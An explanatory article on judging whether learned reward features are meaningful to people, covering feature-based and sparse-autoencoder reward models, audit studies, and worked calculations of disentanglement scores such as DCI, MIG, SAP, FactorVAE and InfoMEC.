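# Measuring whether learned reward features are meaningful to people

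## Rewards built on learned features and what a user must do with them

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to behave in the way that gets it the most reward. The reward is a number computed from the agent's situation by a rule called the reward function. A designer can write this rule by hand for a board game, but for messier tasks designers tend to omit something people care about or leave in a loophole. Researchers therefore often learn the reward function from people's demonstrations, corrections or choices instead. A learned reward function can also be wrong, and then someone has to inspect it.

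That is easiest when the reward is a weighted sum, a form that Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe as a common one:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

Here s is a situation (or, for a language model, a prompt together with a response). Each φᵢ is a reward feature, a number computed from s, and each wᵢ is a weight that determines how much that feature counts and in which direction. The score for a whole stretch of behaviour, called a trajectory, is the sum of the rewards of its moments.

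Take a robot arm that carries a cup past a laptop, a scene from Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. Suppose that only two things vary: a, the cup's distance from the laptop, and t, the cup's tilt. These are the true factors, the properties that really vary in the data and that an evaluator knows about. To keep the arithmetic easy, let both be independent standard normal variables, so that 0 means average and 1 means one standard deviation above it. The user wants R = 2a − t. Distance is good, tilt is bad, and a unit of distance matters twice as much as a unit of tilt. (That last reading only works because a and t share a scale. Bobu and colleagues normalise their features for the same reason.)

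### Where the features come from

The designer can write the features by hand, as code that computes the distance or the tilt. The meaning of each feature is then known, but the list is rarely complete. Bobu and colleagues argue that for most real tasks nobody can name in advance everything that might matter. Learning the reward directly from raw sensor data avoids the need for a list of features but takes a lot of varied data. One demonstration is not enough to determine whether the person was avoiding the laptop, keeping the cup upright or simply taking a curved path out of preference.

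They propose that the user teach each missing feature separately. To teach closeness to the laptop, the user places the arm directly above the laptop and then moves the arm away until the distance feels comfortable. The recorded path is called a feature trace, and the feature's value should fall at every step along it, so a trace of eleven states yields 55 ordered pairs. A neural network learns a function whose value drops along every trace, and an extra training term pushes all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The user never has to assign numbers, which people do unreliably. Non-expert users taught useful features on a simulated arm, though the benefit for the final reward was less clear when the teaching was noisy.

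A learner can also find features without human help, which saves people effort. It compresses a large body of data, such as recorded robot motions, into a few numbers that preserve most of the information, and each number is a learned feature. But the numbers have no names, and nobody told the learner what they should stand for.

For language models the usual starting point is a reward model: a language model whose output engineers replace with a single score r, trained on human comparisons. People see two responses to a prompt x and pick one. The Bradley–Terry model turns a difference in scores into a probability of that choice,

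P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ),

so that equal scores mean 50%, a lead of 1 means 73% and a lead of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The same formula works for robots, with the summed reward of a trajectory in place of r. Nothing in it asks for a reason, so the result is one opaque number.

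One remedy is to train labelled heads, separate outputs that each score a named attribute such as helpfulness or verbosity, and take a weighted sum of their scores. Raters then have to score every attribute, which costs more than picking a winner and leads to more disagreement between them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, also object that the inner workings of each head remain opaque. A head's label names the attribute engineers trained it to score, but its scores may depend on something else.

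The alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and an SAE is a network that rewrites such a list, x, as a few active features out of many. An encoder computes f = TopK(W(x − b)), a much longer list in which TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A decoder then rebuilds x by adding up one fixed direction per active feature, each scaled by its entry in f. Training reduces the squared error between x and the rebuilt list. The hope is that allowing only a few active features at a time will make each feature mean one thing.

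Zhang and colleagues trained an SAE on ordinary web text, froze its encoder inside a Llama 3 model, and used comparisons to train a reward Σ wᵢfᵢ on its features. In the 8-billion-parameter version, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, their settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. GPT-4o described each feature from texts that activate it. One feature described as "ethical considerations" has a weight of about +0.0007, and one described as harmful actions and advice has about −0.0009. This reward is a weighted sum in the sense above, but it has more terms than any user will read.

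Engineers can also add an SAE to an existing reward model. Such a model multiplies its final internal vector by a fixed vector w, so feature i, with decoder direction dᵢ, contributes its activation times w·dᵢ. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for taking reward models apart, computes those weights without running the model again. The SAE never reconstructs the internal vector perfectly, so a small part of the reward belongs to no feature, and that part could contain a fault. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) raises the concern that SAE features trained separately from the reward may not be ones that people's preferences depend on.

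### The same reward with different features

Back to the cup. Suppose that nobody wrote down a and t, and a learner working from unlabelled recordings found these two features instead:

z₁ = (a + t)/√2 and z₂ = (a − t)/√2

Solving for the originals gives a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and t = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Substituting these into 2a − t gives (z₁ + 3z₂)/√2, or about 0.71z₁ + 2.12z₂. This is the same reward, so every situation gets the same number as before and the robot behaves identically. The new features are also independent standard normal variables, so no amount of unlabelled data could show which pair is the "real" one.

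Now the user watches the robot, decides that it tips the cup too much, and wants to double the tilt penalty. If the reward is written with a and t, the user only has to change the weight on t from −1 to −2. If it is written with z₁ and z₂, the user has to change both weights. The new reward, 2a − 2t, equals 2√2·z₂, so the weight on z₁ must be set to 0 and the weight on z₂ raised to 2.83. Doubling only the weight on z₂ would produce 3.5a − 2.5t, which penalizes tilt more but also changes the weight on distance from 2 to 3.5.

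| Reward | Weights on a and t | Weights on z₁ and z₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2a − t (what the user wants at first) | 2, −1 | 0.71, 2.12 |
| 2a − 2t (tilt penalty doubled) | 2, −2 | 0, 2.83 |
| 2a + t (a faulty reward that pays for tilt) | 2, 1 | 2.12, 0.71 |

The last row is a faulty reward that someone should catch. It has a plus sign where there should be a minus sign when written in terms of a and t. In terms of z₁ and z₂, the correct and faulty rewards both have two positive weights, and they differ only in that the two numbers are swapped.

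*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) treats the general problem as a mismatch between the features a person thinks in and the features a robot uses. It lists explainability among the things a good representation should offer, but its formula for alignment measures how closely the best linear transformation can turn the robot's features into the person's, minus a penalty for the number of features. A linear transformation turns z₁ and z₂ into a and t with no error, and both pairs have two features, so they get the same score. That is reasonable if an algorithm will do the translating, but the existence of a translation doesn't help a user who edits the weights by hand.

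### Two jobs for the user

In a specification task, such as fixing the tilt penalty, the user sets or corrects features and weights so that the reward matches what they want. In an audit task, the user examines a finished reward function and identifies where it departs from what was intended, for example by rewarding tilt.

There are two fairly direct ways to measure success at specification. One is to train an agent on the user's reward and see whether it does the job. The other is to check the reward against a person's judgements, without training anything. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for the second. A person picks the better trajectory in each of many pairs, and the coefficient compares those choices with the ones the reward implies. If there are no ties, it is the number of agreements minus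 disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and a reward that agrees with the person on 12 pairs out of 15 scores 0.6. The coefficient doesn't require a correct reward to compare against, but it only measures agreement on the pairs that the person judged.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used both measures in a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. Each participant tuned the eight weights of the reward in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game, to match an expert's preferences over 15 pairs of video clips. All of them could see the total reward their current weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on the final weights and counted how often the lander came down with at least one leg on the pad. The average was 63% for the group with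 the coefficient and 20% for the other group. The size of that gap is very uncertain because the groups had six and five people and the standard errors were near 20 percentage points.

The 20% is the more interesting number here because the participants were specialists with advanced degrees who had a description and pseudocode for each hand-written feature. The group without the coefficient still adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and most of its members ended up with a reward that did not work. So a failed specification does not show that the features were bad. To learn about the features, an experimenter has to keep the task fixed and change only the features.

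An example shows why audits need a different measure. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a neural network to reproduce the reward of a simple grid game, which is 1 when the agent reaches and covers a goal block. Heat maps of the pixels that affect the output made them suspicious, so they built test images by hand. The network output about 1 when the board had no goal, and about 0 when it had two goals and the agent was standing on one of them. The network had learned to give a reward when no goal was visible, which in training happened only when the agent was covering the goal.

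Agents trained on this faulty reward still did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even on a new board with two goals. Anyone who only watched the agent would have missed the fault. Michaud and colleagues point out that if the board also had an object that deletes goals, the same reward would send the agent straight to it.

The obvious way to measure an audit is to plant known faults, then count how many the user finds and how many false alarms the user raises. The experimenter must first decide what counts as a fault. *Value Alignment Verification* (2020) gives a strict definition, under which a robot's reward is exactly aligned with a person's in a given environment if every behaviour that is optimal under the robot's reward is also optimal under the person's. By this definition, 4a − 2t is not a fault, because it ranks everything the same way as 2a − t. A reward that is zero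 everywhere is a fault, because it makes every behaviour optimal. Whether a reward is aligned can depend on the environment, as the grid game shows, so the experimenter also has to say which environments the audit covers.

Sanneman and colleagues measure something slightly weaker, which is how well a person understands a reward after an explanation of it. For their feature ranking score, the person ranks the features by importance, and the researchers split this ranking into pairwise comparisons. The score is the number of comparisons shared with the true ranking divided by the number of distinct comparisons in the two rankings combined. With three features and one pair the wrong way round, the score is 2/4, or 0.5. For their best demonstration score, the person acts out the best behaviour under the reward. The score is 1 if the demonstration earns as much reward as possible and 0 if it earns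 as little as possible. A person could do well on both and still miss a fault in the reward, but someone who can't say which features matter most is unlikely to notice that a weight is wrong.

### What a score has to predict

Studies with people are slow, so researchers mostly judge learned features with scores that a computer can calculate. Disentanglement scores, for instance, measure how well separate learned features capture separate true factors, and fidelity scores measure how well a feature's written description predicts when the feature is active. Whether a high score means that a user will succeed at specifying or auditing a reward is an empirical question about the score's predictive validity. A hiring test, for example, has predictive validity if people who score well on it go on to do the job well. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*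 (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) defines predictive validity as the extent to which measurements predict observable things outside the concept being measured but related to it. To test a feature score for it, researchers would score many sets of features, give them to users with the same target reward, and see whether the higher-scoring sets produce better results.

Sanneman and colleagues ran a similar study. They explained rewards to people with maps that grouped places into regions, and measured each map's distortion, which is the average squared error in predicting the true reward from the region alone. In a grid-navigation experiment, with 45 participants kept for analysis, distortion predicted understanding well. Its rank correlation with feature ranking was −0.83 for one type of reward and −0.97 for the other, and its rank correlation with best demonstration was −0.68 and −0.63.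 In a second experiment, with rewards based on colours, distortion still predicted feature ranking but no longer predicted best demonstration. Distortion was valid there for one purpose but not the other, which is why Wallach and colleagues want validity checked again in every new context.

Easier tests on people cannot safely replace tests of the real task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that how explanations fared when people used them to guess an AI's decision did not predict how they fared when people made real decisions with the AI's help. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict their performance either. A user who calls a feature clear may still set its weight wrongly.

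Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that an arbitrary but repeatable calculation would pass any test of consistency, so a score also needs checking against something known. Chanin audited six scores that researchers use to compare SAEs, partly by applying them to artificial data with 16,384 known features. Two of the six failed, and at some settings both scores got worse the longer an SAE trained. The score based on written descriptions could not be tested on the artificial data, because invented features have no meaning to describe in ordinary language.

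## How the main disentanglement scores are computed

For a long time researchers judged learned features by eye. They changed one feature at a time, had the network redraw the image, and looked at what changed. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, object that this is slow, subjective, and too imprecise for ranking learning methods. In 2017 and 2018 several groups introduced calculated scores to replace visual inspection. Researchers still use these scores. For example, *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) reports its results using one of them.

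The scores are meant to measure three properties, which *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss* (Ridgeway and Mozer, 2018) calls modularity, compactness and explicitness. Features are modular if each one carries information about at most one true factor. They are compact if each factor appears in only one or a few features. They are explicit if a simple function, ideally a linear one, recovers the factors from the features. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) independently proposed nearly the same properties, calling them disentanglement, completeness and informativeness respectively. In that framework, "disentanglement" therefore means only modularity.

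The robot's distance and tilt features, a and t, are modular, compact and explicit. The rotated features, z₁ and z₂, are the scaled sum and difference of a and t. They are perfectly explicit, because a linear formula recovers a and t from them, but they are neither modular nor compact.

Ridgeway and Mozer leave compactness out of their definition because some factors are hard to represent well with one feature. An object's orientation, for example, is an angle from 0° to 360°. A single number puts 359° and 1° at opposite ends of the scale, although they are almost the same orientation. The pair (sin θ, cos θ) keeps them close together but uses two features for one factor. Ridgeway and Mozer grant that compactness makes features easier to interpret. This is rather important for someone who edits reward weights by hand, because preferring one orientation over the others takes two weights if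 the features are a sine and a cosine.

Most of the scores start from a table with a row for each learned feature and a column for each true factor, where each cell holds the strength of the link between them. *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and Their Evaluation* (2020) describes the next step as reducing the table to one number, typically using the gap between the largest and second-largest entry in a row or column. A row shows how many factors one feature mixes (modularity), and a column shows how many features share one factor (compactness). The scores differ in how they measure the links and how they summarise them. Below, zᵢ is learned feature i out of L, and vⱼ is true factor j out of K.

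### DCI

For DCI, each cell holds a feature's importance for predicting a factor. The evaluator takes data with known factor values, computes the learned features for each item, and trains one predictor per factor on all L features. The importance Mᵢⱼ measures how much the predictor of factor j relies on feature i.

Eastwood and Williams use two kinds of predictor, lasso and random forests. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. With all inputs and targets rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, Mᵢⱼ is the absolute value of the weight. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, which each make a series of splits such as "is feature 3 above 0.2?". For a random forest, Mᵢⱼ is the proportion of splits that use feature i.

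For disentanglement, the evaluator divides each row by its sum, pᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ / Σₖ Mᵢₖ, and computes

Dᵢ = 1 + (Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ) / log K.

The fraction is the negative of the row's entropy, which measures how evenly the importance is spread, scaled so that an even spread gives −1. A feature that matters for only one factor gets Dᵢ = 1, and one that matters equally for all factors gets 0. The overall score is the weighted average D = Σᵢ ρᵢDᵢ, where ρᵢ is row i's share of the total importance in the table.

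Completeness is the same calculation on columns, with qᵢⱼ = Mᵢⱼ / Σₖ Mₖⱼ and Cⱼ = 1 + (Σᵢ qᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ) / log L, followed by an unweighted average over factors. Informativeness is the prediction error of the K predictors, reported separately. Because it is an error, lower is better in the original version.

Suppose that a learner has nearly separated the cup's two factors and the predictors give these importances:

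| | Distance | Tilt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Both rows already sum to 1. With base-2 logarithms, log K = 1 and the entropy of (0.9, 0.1) is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469, so D₁ = 0.531. The entropy of (0.2, 0.8) is 0.722, so D₂ = 0.278. Each row holds half of the total importance, so D = 0.5 × 0.531 + 0.5 × 0.278 ≈ 0.40.

Each column is first rescaled to sum to 1. Distance has importances 0.9 and 0.2, which become 0.818 and 0.182, with entropy 0.684 and C₁ = 0.316. Tilt has 0.1 and 0.8, which become 0.111 and 0.889, with entropy 0.503 and C₂ = 0.497. The average is about 0.41. Many people would call these features fairly clean, but their DCI scores are about 0.4 because even a small amount of mixing raises entropy steeply.

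The weights ρᵢ are needed because a learner often has more features than there are factors, and some contribute nothing. If the example had a third feature with importances (0.01, 0.01), its Dᵢ would be 0 because its importance is evenly split. An unweighted average would fall to 0.27, but the weighted average would fall only from 0.405 to 0.401.

For the rotated cup features, the best predictors are a = 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ and t = 0.71z₁ − 0.71z₂, so all four importances are 0.71. Every row and column is split evenly and has an entropy of 1, so disentanglement and completeness are both 0. The prediction error is also 0, because a and t can be recovered exactly from the features.

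Eastwood and Williams themselves warn that disentanglement and completeness are not valid in a case like this, because the score depends on which rotation the learner happened to find. The 0 therefore reflects bad luck rather than the quality of the learning method. But it fairly describes what the user faces, because the user has to set weights on whichever pair the learner produced.

The choice of predictor also affects the score. Eastwood and Williams tested several networks on 200,000 computer-drawn teapots that varied in five factors (two viewing angles and three colour channels). One was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each image into a few noisy numbers and rebuilds the image from them. Its disentanglement was 0.67 with lasso and 0.86 with random forests, for the same features. The prediction error fell from 0.37 to 0.09, so much of the information in the features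 was in a form that a linear predictor couldn't use.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, revised the scheme. They rescale each column to sum to 1 before scoring the rows, which gives every factor equal influence (the example matrix barely notices, at 0.403 instead of 0.405). They turn informativeness round to 1 minus the error, so that 1 is best. And they add a score for how easy the information is to use. The evaluator trains a series of predictors of growing capacity, for example ever deeper trees, and plots error against capacity. The explicitness score is

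E = 1 − (area between the curve and its lowest error) / (area of a reference triangle),

where the triangle is what one would get if the error fell in a straight line from a baseline guess to the best possible value. E is 1 if the simplest predictor already does as well as any, and 0 if the error falls in that straight line.

They also proved what perfect scores guarantee when the predictor is linear and there are as many learned features as factors, all on a common scale. If disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, the learned features are the true factors, apart from their order and possible flips of sign. If only informativeness and explicitness are 1, the features may be any reversible linear mixture of the factors, such as the rotated cup pair.

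Eastwood and colleagues made features by mixing, almost evenly, the true labels of seven factors in photographs of a robot arm. In theory such features score 0 on disentanglement and completeness and 1 on informativeness and explicitness. With small neural networks as predictors, the measured values were 0.13, 0.22, 1.0 and 1.0. Across 30 learned sets of features, explicitness correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear predictors on 14 artificial tasks, while disentanglement and completeness correlated much more weakly. This correlation is good evidence about features that a program will use, but not about features whose weights a person will edit.

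### The mutual information gap and SAP

Importances depend on a trained predictor and its settings. Chen, Li and colleagues argued in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs* (2018) that classifier-based scores tend to be ad hoc and sensitive to such settings. They filled the cells with mutual information instead.

The entropy H(v) of a factor is the uncertainty about its value, in bits: 1 bit for two equally likely values and 5 bits for 32. The mutual information I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v|z) is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once the feature's value is known. It covers any kind of dependence, including curved relationships that a linear predictor misses. For each factor, the mutual information gap (MIG) subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, divides by the factor's entropy, and averages:

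MIG = (1/K) Σⱼ [ I(z*; vⱼ) − I(z°; vⱼ) ] / H(vⱼ).

Here z* is the feature that carries the most information about vⱼ, and z° is the feature that carries the second most. The division puts the score between 0 and 1.

Chen and colleagues considered averaging the highest values without subtracting the second-highest. That would do little to lower the score of rotated features, each of which holds a decent amount of information about several factors. It would also ignore redundancy, where two features carry the same factor. The gap between the highest and second-highest values shrinks in both cases.

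If the four numbers in the example matrix were mutual information divided by entropy, the gap would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 for distance and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for tilt, for a MIG of 0.7. For the rotated cup features, the squared correlation between any feature and any factor is ½. For normal variables this gives a mutual information of −½ log₂(1 − ½) = 0.5 bits in all four cells. Both gaps are 0, and so is MIG. (Dividing by entropy requires a factor with discrete values, so an evaluator would first sort distances and tilts into bins. The four cells stay equal as long as both factors have the same bins, symmetric around zero.)

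Two published MIG figures are comparable only if both groups made the same choices in estimating mutual information. Chen and colleagues drew 10,000 samples for each value of each factor, which took a few minutes per dataset. Many later implementations instead sort features and factors into bins and count, so their results depend on the number of bins. A VAE represents each feature as a mean plus some noise, so MIG can be computed on either the means or noisy samples. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* does both and finds lower values with the noise, as one would expect.

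MIG measures compactness, so a feature can encode two factors without lowering the score. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) point this out in their review of these scores, *Measuring Disentanglement*, and describe two later variants that address it. MIG-sup takes the gap along the rows, between the two factors that share the most information with a feature. JEMMIG still takes the gap along the columns but adds the joint entropy of a factor and its most informative feature, which increases with any other information in that feature.

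The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score has the same structure with simpler contents. *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (2017) introduced it as a closer match to what people see when they vary one feature at a time. Its cells hold how well a single feature predicts a single factor. As *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) sets out, that means R², the share of variance a straight line explains, for continuous factors, and balanced classification accuracy for discrete ones. With Sᵢⱼ for the cells,

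SAP = (1/K) Σⱼ (highest Sᵢⱼ in column j − second-highest Sᵢⱼ in column j).

Each rotated cup feature explains half the variance of each factor, so SAP is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. According to *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019), SAP and MIG both reflect completeness. The paper that introduced SAP acknowledges that a low score therefore does not rule out good disentanglement, since two features may both track one factor and nothing else. It suggests grouping correlated features first and then scoring the groups.

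### Ridgeway and Mozer's pair of scores

Ridgeway and Mozer measure only modularity and explicitness because they do not count compactness as part of disentanglement. They preferred their own formulas to DCI because DCI requires the evaluator to tune two settings, the lasso penalty and the tree depth.

Their modularity score also uses mutual information, which they estimate by sorting each feature's values into 20 bins of equal width. For feature i, let v* be the factor it tells most about. An ideal feature would have the same mutual information with v* and none with any other factor. The score measures the squared departure from that ideal:

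modularity of zᵢ = 1 − Σ I(zᵢ; vⱼ)² / [ (K − 1) · I(zᵢ; v*)² ], with the sum over all factors except v*.

The overall modularity score is the unweighted average of the features' scores. In the rotated cup example, each feature carries 0.5 bits of information about distance and 0.5 bits about tilt, so the fraction is 0.25/0.25 = 1 and the score is 0.

Squaring reduces the penalty for weak links to a second factor. If the entries in the example matrix are treated as mutual information, feature 1 scores 1 − 0.01/0.81 = 0.988 and feature 2 scores 1 − 0.04/0.64 = 0.938, for an average of 0.96. Feature 2's link with distance is a quarter as strong as its link with tilt, but this lowers its score by only 6%.

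The explicitness score is the average performance of simple classifiers. For each value of each factor, the evaluator trains a logistic regression, a classifier with a flat boundary, to distinguish that value from all the others using all the features. The evaluator scores each classifier by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that it ranks a random item with the value above a random item without it. Guessing gives 0.5, but Carbonneau and colleagues rescale the score so that guessing gives 0.

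In the cup example, the boundary z₁ + z₂ = 0 perfectly separates near distances from far ones, split at the average, and z₁ − z₂ = 0 does the same for tilt. Explicitness is therefore 1, the same as for a and t themselves.

Modularity and explicitness have to be read together. If both learned features are copies of distance and neither contains any tilt, each depends on a single factor, so the modularity score is a perfect 1. But a user with these features could not penalise tilt. The explicitness score is only 0.75, because the classifiers get an AUC of 1 for distance and 0.5 for tilt.

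### Scores that hold one factor still

The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores rely on interventions instead of a table of strengths. The evaluator produces data in which one factor stays fixed while the rest vary, then checks whether the fixed factor can be identified from the features.

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, introduced the first of these scores along with a learning method, a VAE that multiplies the penalty on the information in its features by a number β above 1. They argued that checking whether features are uncorrelated is not enough, because features can be independent without lining up with the factors, as with the rotated cup features.

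To compute the BetaVAE score, the evaluator picks a factor at random, say object size. A simulator then draws pairs of images in which both members have the same size and everything else is random. The evaluator computes the features of both images, takes the absolute difference for each feature, and averages over the pairs in the batch:

d = (1/B) Σ |z(image 1) − z(image 2)|, summed over the B pairs.

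If one feature captures size and nothing else, its entry in d is close to 0. After many batches with different fixed factors, the evaluator trains a linear classifier to predict the fixed factor from d. The score is the classifier's accuracy.

Kim and Mnih found three faults in this score. It can depend on how the classifier is trained. A linear classifier can also combine several features, so spreading a factor over them need not lower the score. The worst fault is that accuracy reaches 100% when the learner has separated all factors but one, because the classifier can pick the remaining factor whenever none of the other factors' entries is near 0. They show a β-VAE that got a perfect score by capturing the horizontal position, vertical position and size of simple shapes, even though it ignored their orientation.

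Their replacement is the FactorVAE score, named after the learning method in the same paper. The evaluator again fixes one factor per batch, but divides each feature by its standard deviation over the whole dataset and notes which feature varies least within the batch. Each batch counts as one vote linking that feature to the fixed factor, and each feature is assigned the factor with which it has the most votes. The score is the proportion of new batches in which the least-varying feature's assigned factor is the one that was fixed. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) used batches of 200 images, with 800 batches for the votes and another 800 for the test. A majority vote has no training settings, and identifying a factor by elimination no longer works, because a factor needs a feature of its own to get votes.

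On the rotated cup features, both scores are at chance, which is 50% with two factors, because z₁ and z₂ vary by the same amount whether distance or tilt is fixed. This depends on the rotation being exactly 45 degrees. At 30 degrees, both scores would be 100%.

β itself turned out to have a price. Ridgeway and Mozer trained β-VAEs on images of video game characters and found that raising β improved modularity and made explicitness worse. A single overall score could easily have hidden that.

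### InfoMEC

Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023), in *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, rebuilt the set with several known weaknesses in mind. Their scores for modularity, explicitness and compactness, together called InfoMEC, start from mutual information divided by the factor's entropy, as in MIG. Write Nᵢⱼ = I(zᵢ; vⱼ)/H(vⱼ) for the cells. Then

InfoM = [ average over features of (largest Nᵢⱼ in row i / sum of row i) − 1/K ] / (1 − 1/K),

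InfoC = [ average over factors of (largest Nᵢⱼ in column j / sum of column j) − 1/L ] / (1 − 1/L).

The subtraction and division rescale the result so that an even spread gives 0 and a single nonzero cell gives 1. In the rotated cup example, the largest cell is half of its row and half of its column, so both scores are (½ − ½)/(1 − ½) = 0. The example matrix has an InfoM of (0.85 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.70 and an InfoC of 0.71.

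The ratio of a feature's largest link to the sum of its links takes every factor into account, while the gap between its two largest links ignores the rest. For example, two features whose links with four factors are (0.9, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have a gap of 0.4, although the second mixes the factors much more. The largest link makes up 64% of the total for the first feature and 38% for the second.

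To compute InfoE, the evaluator fits a linear model (logistic regression for discrete factors) to predict each factor from all features, then measures the share of the factor's uncertainty that the model removes. This share is R² for a continuous factor, and it is 1 for the cup.

Hsu and colleagues make three other fixes, all to how the scores are estimated. For continuous features, they replace bins with an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points, after showing that binned results depend strongly on the choice of bins. They also exclude inactive features before averaging, and count a continuous feature as inactive if its range is less than a twentieth of the largest. Finally, each cell involves only one feature and one factor, so InfoM and InfoC don't depend on a large jointly trained predictor, unlike DCI with random forests, whose results change with tree depth.

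Hsu and colleagues computed both sets of scores for many learned representations on four image datasets. The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.80 for modularity, 0.77 for explicitness and 0.59 for compactness. So the two modularity scores mostly rank the representations in the same order, but the two compactness scores do so less consistently. Averaged over the datasets, the learning method that Chen and colleagues published alongside MIG scored higher than Hsu and colleagues' own method on InfoC (0.59 to 0.50) but lower on DCI completeness (0.27 to 0.47).

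### The scores side by side

The table gives the property each score is meant to measure and the score's value for the two examples. The four numbers in the example matrix stand for importances, mutual information divided by entropy, or R², depending on the score. A dash means that the score can't be computed from such a matrix alone.

| Score | Property | Rotated cup features | Example matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
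| DCI disentanglement | Modularity | 0 | 0.40 |
| DCI completeness | Compactness | 0 | 0.41 |
| DCI informativeness | Explicitness | Error of 0 (perfect) | – |
| MIG | Compactness | 0 | 0.70 |
| SAP | Compactness | 0 | 0.70 |
| Modularity score | Modularity | 0 | 0.96 |
| Explicitness score | Explicitness | 1 | – |
| BetaVAE | Modularity | 50% (chance) | – |
| FactorVAE | Modularity | 50% (chance) | – |
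| InfoM | Modularity | 0 | 0.70 |
| InfoC | Compactness | 0 | 0.71 |
| InfoE | Explicitness | 1 | – |

Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE score arguably does not measure compactness, though Ridgeway and Mozer list it as covering both compactness and modularity. When Carbonneau and colleagues made features that contained every factor twice, or four times, the score stayed at 1.0, so it does not penalise a lack of compactness caused by duplication.

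In the last column, the same slight mixing gets 0.40 on one modularity score and 0.96 on another. Knowing that a set of reward features has "a modularity of 0.9" is therefore of little use without knowing which formula produced it, and a cut-off that works for one score can't be used for another.

### What the evaluator has to know already

All of these scores require a list of the true factors and samples labelled with their values. Eastwood and Williams say that their framework is limited to synthetic data where the factors are available. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores also require batches in which a chosen factor is constant, so they need a simulator or a dataset large enough to contain many items that share a value.

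The scores also assume that the factors are independent. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit photographs, where type and colour are distinct but correlated in the data. A feature for type then also carries information about colour, which lowers its modularity even if the learner worked correctly.

These demands are easy to meet for a simulated robot arm, because the program that draws the scene already contains the cup's distance and tilt. For a home robot's camera recordings, someone would have to measure both in thousands of frames. For a reward model that scores essays or medical advice, nobody has a complete list of what varies between responses. An evaluator who did have labels for everything that matters could often train the reward features on those labels directly, instead of having to discover them. In practice, researchers therefore compute the scores on benchmark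 images with known factors, pick the learning method that does best there, and trust that it will also separate the factors in data where nobody can check. Kim and Mnih say that for data without known factors, the only workable option at the time was to vary one feature at a time and look at the results, which is the method the scores were meant to replace.

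## Cases the disentanglement scores get wrong

A score is hard to check on a trained network because nobody knows exactly how the network's features depend on the true factors. Carbonneau and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the network with formulas that turn true factors into features, so they knew the right answer before they computed any score.

One test began with eight features that each copied one factor, then replaced them step by step with random noise. Most scores were near 0 once only noise remained, but DCI disentanglement and completeness stayed above 0.3 when the predictor was a lasso. These two scores depend only on how unevenly the predictor's weights are spread. A lasso can't predict anything from noise, but it still gives a few features small weights and sets others to zero.

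In another test, every feature was a blend of two factors. The BetaVAE score stayed at 100% even for an equal blend, because its classifier can identify a factor from a pair of features. MIG fell to 0 for the equal blend. That score is reasonable, but a blend of all eight factors would also score 0.

### Features that break modularity by construction

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, built test features in the same way from three factors, y₁, y₂ and y₃, each with eleven values from 0 to 1. Their definition of modularity is stricter than the one behind DCI. Slot 1 is reserved for y₁, slot 2 for y₂ and slot 3 for y₃. A slot can hold several numbers, but all of them must depend only on the slot's own factor. These three constructions break the rule:

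| Name | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | MIG | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duplicate | y₁, y₂, y₃ | y₁, y₂, y₃ | y₃ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Complement | y₂, y₃ | y₁, y₃ | y₁, y₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Misalignment | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

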